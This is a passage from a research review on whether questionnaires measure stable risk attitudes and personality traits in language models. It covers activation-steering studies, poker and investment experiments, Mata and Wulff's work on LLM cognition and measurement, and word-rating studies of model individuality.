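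The correlation for risk taking was low even in the best case. Noise may have lowered it, since the models' answers about the card game correlated at only 0.23 between the two settings. All these figures compare runs of a single model, so they don't show whether the questions could rank different models by caution.

### Changing the answers without changing the choices

A questionnaire and a card game are very different prompts, so they may put a model into different internal states. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed this by making the same internal change to the model during both.

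As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. In most of their methods, the researchers averaged the activations for risk-seeking material, did the same for risk-averse material, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a "direction", a pattern of changes that they could then add while the model was doing something else:

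new activations = old activations + dose × direction

They did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and DOSPERT, which asks about willingness to take specific risks, and played the card game and the balloon game. The researchers added and subtracted each direction and measured the difference. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. Each case in the following table combines a method, a model and a test.

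| Source of the direction | Moved self-report | Moved behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of traits | 31 of 40 cases | 0 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 cases |
| Instructions for a game | 24 of 32 cases | 11 of 16 cases |

Directions built from trait descriptions could make a model describe itself as a risk-taker, but they didn't make it flip more cards or pump the balloon further, even when applied more strongly.

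The directions built from instructions seemed to affect both. But in both games the riskier choice is also the larger number, so an instruction to take risks may just push the model toward large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed such surface cues, the directions kept only 32 percent of their effect on behavior. The researchers also combined a direction that moved self-report with one that moved behavior, and reversed one of them. In 69 to 89 percent of these combinations, the model reported more risk taking but chose less risk, or the other way round.

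This is good evidence that answers and choices depend on largely separate internal features in these models. It is less clear that either feature is a general attitude to risk. Trait descriptions closely resemble questionnaire items, and the models' own choices came from the games, so each direction worked best on material similar to its source. Directions built from choices in one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other. The models were also small, and researchers may be able to make answers and choices differ more than they would in ordinary use.

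### Stable risk taking

Models often make quite consistent choices. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six leading models play poker in 30 sessions of 100 hands, first against copies of themselves and then against one another. They recorded how often each model entered a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent of hands, while the three most conservative models entered between 18 and 23 percent. Four of the six models played much the same way when they faced the others, but GPT-5.4, the most aggressive, became more aggressive, and Gemini 3.1 Pro became even more careful.

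Most models also played fewer hands when the compulsory bets went up, as a sensible player would. But poker play depends on skill as well as risk preference, so a model that plays many hands may be overrating its cards.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared how much risk six models took when flying a drone, prioritizing patients and investing money. They asked each model how dangerous the situation was before it acted, which let them separate its judgment of the danger from its willingness to accept it. Five of the models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Including Grok 4 lowers the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others from 1 to 0.33, so the result depends heavily on which models are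 included.

In the largest study, *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models two self-report questions and three investment tasks, 100 times each. When they multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the models' original ranks explained between 45 and 95 percent of the variance in their new ranks.

This stability doesn't show that a questionnaire is valid. Suppose one model always enters 45 percent of poker hands and always rates its willingness to take risks at 3 out of 10, while another always enters 18 percent and always rates itself 7. Both the behavior and the answers are repeatable, yet the questionnaire ranks the two models in the wrong order. Rong and colleagues didn't give their models a questionnaire, so their results can't show whether one would have predicted the play. If a model's answers are unrelated to its stable behavior, noise in the behavior can't explain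 why.

Ouyang and colleagues provide the best evidence against a general gap between models' answers and their behavior. They asked each model whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and compared its answers with its choices in three tasks. In one investment task, models that more often called themselves risk-loving put more money at risk. In the other two tasks, models that more often called themselves risk-averse took less risk. They randomized the order of the labels, so a habit of picking the first option wouldn't explain the result.

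Ouyang and colleagues asked models for different things than Contreras did, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-zero correlations that Contreras found across models. Ouyang and colleagues' question explained each label in terms of certain and uncertain outcomes, which is close to a description of the tasks that followed. Contreras compared general self-descriptions with free-form replies to users. A narrow question may therefore predict a narrow set of similar choices even when a personality score predicts very little. Because all three of Ouyang and colleagues' tasks were about investing money, they don't show whether a model that calls itself risk-averse would also be cautious in, say, a medical emergency.

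Training can also shift a model's answers and choices in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. Its rating of its own willingness to take risks fell from 6.28 to 4.05 out of 10, and its average investment in one task fell from $5.65 to $1.05 out of $10. When told to be risk-loving, the retrained model invested nothing in that task, while the original model invested $8.16. So a persona that changes one model's choices may not change another's.

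### How the human and model gaps compare

On the surface, the gap between what models say and what they do resembles the one in people. Self-reports and behavioral tasks barely agree in people either, with an average correlation of 0.06 in the 2017 study by Frey and colleagues. Broad traits weakly predict single acts in both people and models. Behavior in one game can also poorly predict behavior in another. Behavioral tasks given to people correlate weakly with one another, and the internal directions that changed models' choices in one game had little effect in the other.

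In people, self-reports agreed with one another better than the tasks did and had some support from outside records. Much of this evidence is missing for models. Besides the usual rating items, Contreras wrote items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. Although the two formats were about the same tendencies, they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

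People's self-reports of impulsivity also match the judgments of acquaintances far better than models' self-reports matched the ratings that Contreras collected. The comparison is a little unfair, because friends have known the person for years and the raters saw only a sample of each model's replies. But the raters and the AI judges agreed with each other based on those replies.

Memory may account for part of the difference. People can draw on remembered episodes when they describe themselves, as Frey and colleagues suggested, but a model starting a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier choices. Its intentions and behavior agreed best within a single conversation, where it does have its earlier answers.

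## What Mata has written on language models, and whether they have traits to measure

Mata does not seem to have said anything directly about giving questionnaires to LLMs. He has co-written papers on whether it makes sense to say that LLMs think, and on how psychologists can use LLMs in research. Both subjects bear on whether the tests or the models are at fault for the poor test results, which is still an open question.

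### "Just" a machine

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) respond to people who dismiss LLMs as "just" something simple. They call this "Justaism", a label from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They use "cognition" broadly, to cover thought, reasoning and understanding.

One form of Justaism is the claim that an LLM is just a next-token predictor. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and critics infer that such a simple objective could not produce anything as complex as cognition. Hussain and colleagues reply that by this reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction. A system with a simple objective can acquire complex abilities that help it meet that objective. An LLM might predict human writing better,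 for example, if it modeled the aims of the people who wrote it. They add that, according to some prominent theories, the brain also has a simple predictive objective, and that most LLMs now go through further training after the prediction stage.

The analogy shows that a simple objective need not produce a simple system. But it gives no reason to think that LLMs have cognition, because evolution also produced bacteria and grass. Hussain and colleagues accept that the question needs more research and that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text.

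The other form is that an LLM is just a machine, so attributing cognition to it is a basic error. In the strongest version, cognition is human by definition. Hussain and colleagues call this logically valid but unproductive, and point out that research on animals advanced when scientists stopped reserving terms like "emotion" and "self-awareness" for people. A milder version is that claims of machine cognition need very strong evidence, because people readily see thought in even the simplest machines. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also have the opposite bias, since they tend to think of human minds as exceptional and often prefer a human's advice to equally good or better advice from an algorithm.

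The reply to the strong version works, since we can't learn what machines can do from a definition that excludes them. The reply to the milder version is less convincing, because two opposite biases need not be equally strong, and someone may distrust an algorithm's advice for reasons unrelated to whether it thinks. Caution seems especially reasonable with questionnaires, because it is easy to read too much into the first-person statements a model produces.

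Hussain and colleagues neither define cognition nor argue that LLMs have it. They also set aside more substantial objections, such as the argument that handling symbols is different from understanding what they mean. Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that sophisticated LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions.

### What a failed test shows

Hussain and colleagues want researchers to apply the same standards to people and LLMs. If a psychologist gave a Portuguese questionnaire to someone who reads only German, she would throw away the scores, but she wouldn't conclude that the person had no personality. Researchers can likewise reject a questionnaire for LLMs without denying that LLMs have cognition or stable dispositions. Under the same standards, nobody should credit a model with a trait based on scores that a psychologist would reject in a person.

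Philosophers make this point by distinguishing competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the example of LLMs miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. The mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In their view, a failure is strong evidence against an ability only when the lack of that ability is the best explanation for the failure.

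This defense is weaker for traits than for abilities. A person can know how to swim and never do it, but psychologists would not call a willingness to take risks a trait if it never showed in any choice or rating. Repeated failures on *good* tests would therefore be evidence that the trait is missing.

Whether LLMs think is also a separate question from whether they have traits. Meyer and colleagues cite the rebuttal paper when they warn against concluding too early that LLMs lack dispositions, but that paper is about thought and reasoning. A model could reason very well about lotteries and still have no risk attitude of its own, only the one the prompt suggested.

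### Language models as research tools

Wulff and Mata (2025) reviewed the uses of language models in research on the mind in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, first released as *Advancing Cognitive Science with LLMs*. They describe three roles for a language model: a tool, for example for mapping a scattered literature; a model of human cognition that predicts what people will choose in an experiment; and a source of information about the culture that produced its training text. None of these roles involves testing the model for traits of its own, and a model can predict human behavior without sharing the traits behind it.

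Their discussion of measurement is about tests for humans. Psychologists have produced so many tests that one database lists more than 38,000 constructs (the things that tests are meant to measure), and researchers have used a large portion of them only once or twice. In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025), Wulff and Mata describe two resulting confusions. In the jingle fallacy, researchers assume that two tests are equivalent because they have the same name. For example, one "orderliness" scale includes the item "I do unexpected things" and another includes "I can never find anything", but a spontaneous person may be tidy. In the jangle fallacy, researchers use different names, such as "grit" and "conscientiousness", for what may be the same thing.

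In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (2025), Wulff and Mata used text embeddings to look for both problems. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wulff and Mata computed embeddings for thousands of personality items, the scales that contain them and the names of hundreds of constructs. Two scales may be a case of jingle if they have the same name but very different embeddings, or jangle if they have different names but similar embeddings. In one demonstration, Wulff and Mata reduced the number of constructs by about 75 percent.

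The embeddings reproduced well the relationships between items and scales observed in data from people. But similar wording doesn't prove that two scales measure the same trait, so researchers need human answers before they merge any. In their review, Wulff and Mata warn that automated merging could erase real differences, and suggest that researchers document their criteria and the alternatives.

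This work shows that language models contain a lot of information about how questionnaire items relate to one another. A model can encode the fact that people who like parties tend to be talkative without being extraverted itself. The same information may help explain why models play assigned personas so consistently.

Several other pitfalls in the review also matter for testing models. Models may have seen the tests in training, and their training text overrepresents Western populations. When researchers ask an LLM to simulate people from different groups, the results can change with the model version or the prompt. Wulff and Mata also write that accurate predictions may be enough when an LLM is a tool for processing data, but that researchers who treat it as a model of cognition also need to understand how it produces them.

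The jingle fallacy normally involves two tests, but it could also arise when one test is given to both people and language models. Scores on an extraversion scale mostly reflect the trait in people but response bias in the models that Meyer and colleagues tested, so calling both scores "extraversion" would be the same kind of mistake. Wulff and Mata don't make this argument.

### A faulty test or an absent trait

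Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* that giving a personality questionnaire to a model requires assuming that the trait exists in the model and that a tool designed for humans can measure it. Poor scores could mean that either assumption is false.

The first objection to the tests is that many of their items may not apply to LLMs. "I like to go to parties", for example, assumes that the respondent has a body and free time. Meyer and colleagues note that many items presuppose embodiment or volition, which LLMs either lack or have only on a contested view, and cite a 2026 preprint by Hussain, Mata and Wulff, *How human-like is LLM cognition?*, in support. If the items are the problem, models might show stable profiles when researchers ask about things that apply to them.

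One argument against language models having traits is that developers design them to adapt to context. The same model can play a stern tax adviser in one conversation and a pirate in the next. Apart from tendencies that come from training, such as helpfulness or flattery, a model may have no stable traits.

Better items have not solved the problem so far. Zierahn and colleagues found only small differences between models even with reworded items, and Contreras's questionnaire for models barely predicted their behavior. Strange items are therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. The models could still have traits, though. Similar training could give most of them much the same traits, and the answer format could be at fault, since both studies asked for answers from a fixed set of options.

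Researchers could test that possibility fairly easily. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of a questionnaire's items, so that a habit of choosing high numbers would cancel out without rewording the items. Nobody had tried this when they wrote. They also point to a test of political bias in which models write open-ended replies to many paraphrases of a proposition, and researchers classify the stance of each reply. If models still showed no consistent differences on tests like these, the better explanation would be that they lack the trait.

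Meyer and colleagues also found more response bias on the risk tests (0.51 on average) than on the personality tests (0.30 on the same scale). They suggest that training text may contain more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, the better results on personality tests may reflect familiarity with the material rather than a trait.

### What counts as one respondent

In human studies, one person is one respondent. With LLMs, the respondent could be a set of weights (the numbers learned in training), a persona that those weights produce, or a single conversation. The choice affects reliability because it determines which differences in scores count as noise.

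Suppose several models each play the same 50 personas and fill in a questionnaire repeatedly, and that 10 percent of the variance in scores comes from differences between models, 70 percent from differences between personas and 20 percent from noise. The reliability of a single score then depends on what counts as a respondent. If each set of weights is a respondent, differences between personas also count as noise, and the reliability is 0.10. If each persona on each model is a respondent, the reliability is 0.80.

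Meyer and colleagues counted each model as one respondent, and counted different sizes of the same model family separately because developers train each size as a distinct system. They acknowledge that what makes a model an individual is an open question. A single conversation could also plausibly count as the individual, since Tosato and colleagues found that earlier questions and replies can change later replies.

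The right unit to measure probably depends on the purpose. A company choosing between models needs to know what stays the same across thousands of conversations under the instructions it plans to add. Somebody confiding in a chatbot may care only whether its character stays the same for the rest of the evening. Knowing a persona's traits would help that person, but the company wouldn't learn much from them about the same weights under other instructions.

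### Individuality in word ratings

Kriegmair and Wulff looked for stable differences between sets of weights by having models rate words rather than describe themselves. Ten models rated each word five times on each of 14 scales, which gave 74.9 million usable ratings. The words came from psychNorms, a collection of existing word ratings that Mata helped to compile, although Mata is not an author of the study.

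The researchers divided each rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + shared view of the word + model's general lean + model's particular reaction to the word + noise

Suppose the overall average for excitement is 4 on a scale from 1 to 9. The models tend to rate "thunder" 2 points above that, and one model rates everything half a point too high. We would expect that model to give "thunder" a 6.5. If its five ratings average 7.5, the effect specific to this model and word is about +1. If one of the five ratings was an 8, the extra half point is noise. With only one rating per word, we couldn't separate the specific effect from noise.

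The shared view of the words accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance, almost twice the 16.9 percent for particular reactions. The figure for particular reactions ranged from 4.8 percent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 percent for how masculine or feminine it is. To check that the method wasn't finding patterns in noise, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any particular reactions. The method then attributed less than 0.033 percent of the variance to such reactions.

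The equation doesn't remove every habit in how a model uses a scale, however. Two models might rank all the words identically, with one using only the numbers 3 to 7 and the other using 1 to 9. The second would rate exciting words higher and dull words lower than the first, and the equation would count these differences as particular reactions.

A further analysis makes it unlikely that models differ only in how widely they spread their ratings. The researchers predicted each model's particular reactions on one scale from its reactions on the other 13, and then from other models' reactions. A model's own reactions predicted 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance as other models' did. If spread were the only difference, all the models' reactions would follow the same pattern, and other models' reactions should predict about as well as a model's own.

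This is good evidence that models differ from one another in stable ways, but much weaker evidence that they have traits like those in personality tests. Kriegmair and Wulff suggest that rating so many words reveals how a model would evaluate "virtually any situation", which seems too strong. A model that rates the word "gamble" as unusually exciting may still turn down a bad bet. They leave open whether the ratings are linked to behavior and whether the differences persist when words appear in context. They also didn't compare the word ratings with questionnaire scores or measure willingness to take risks.
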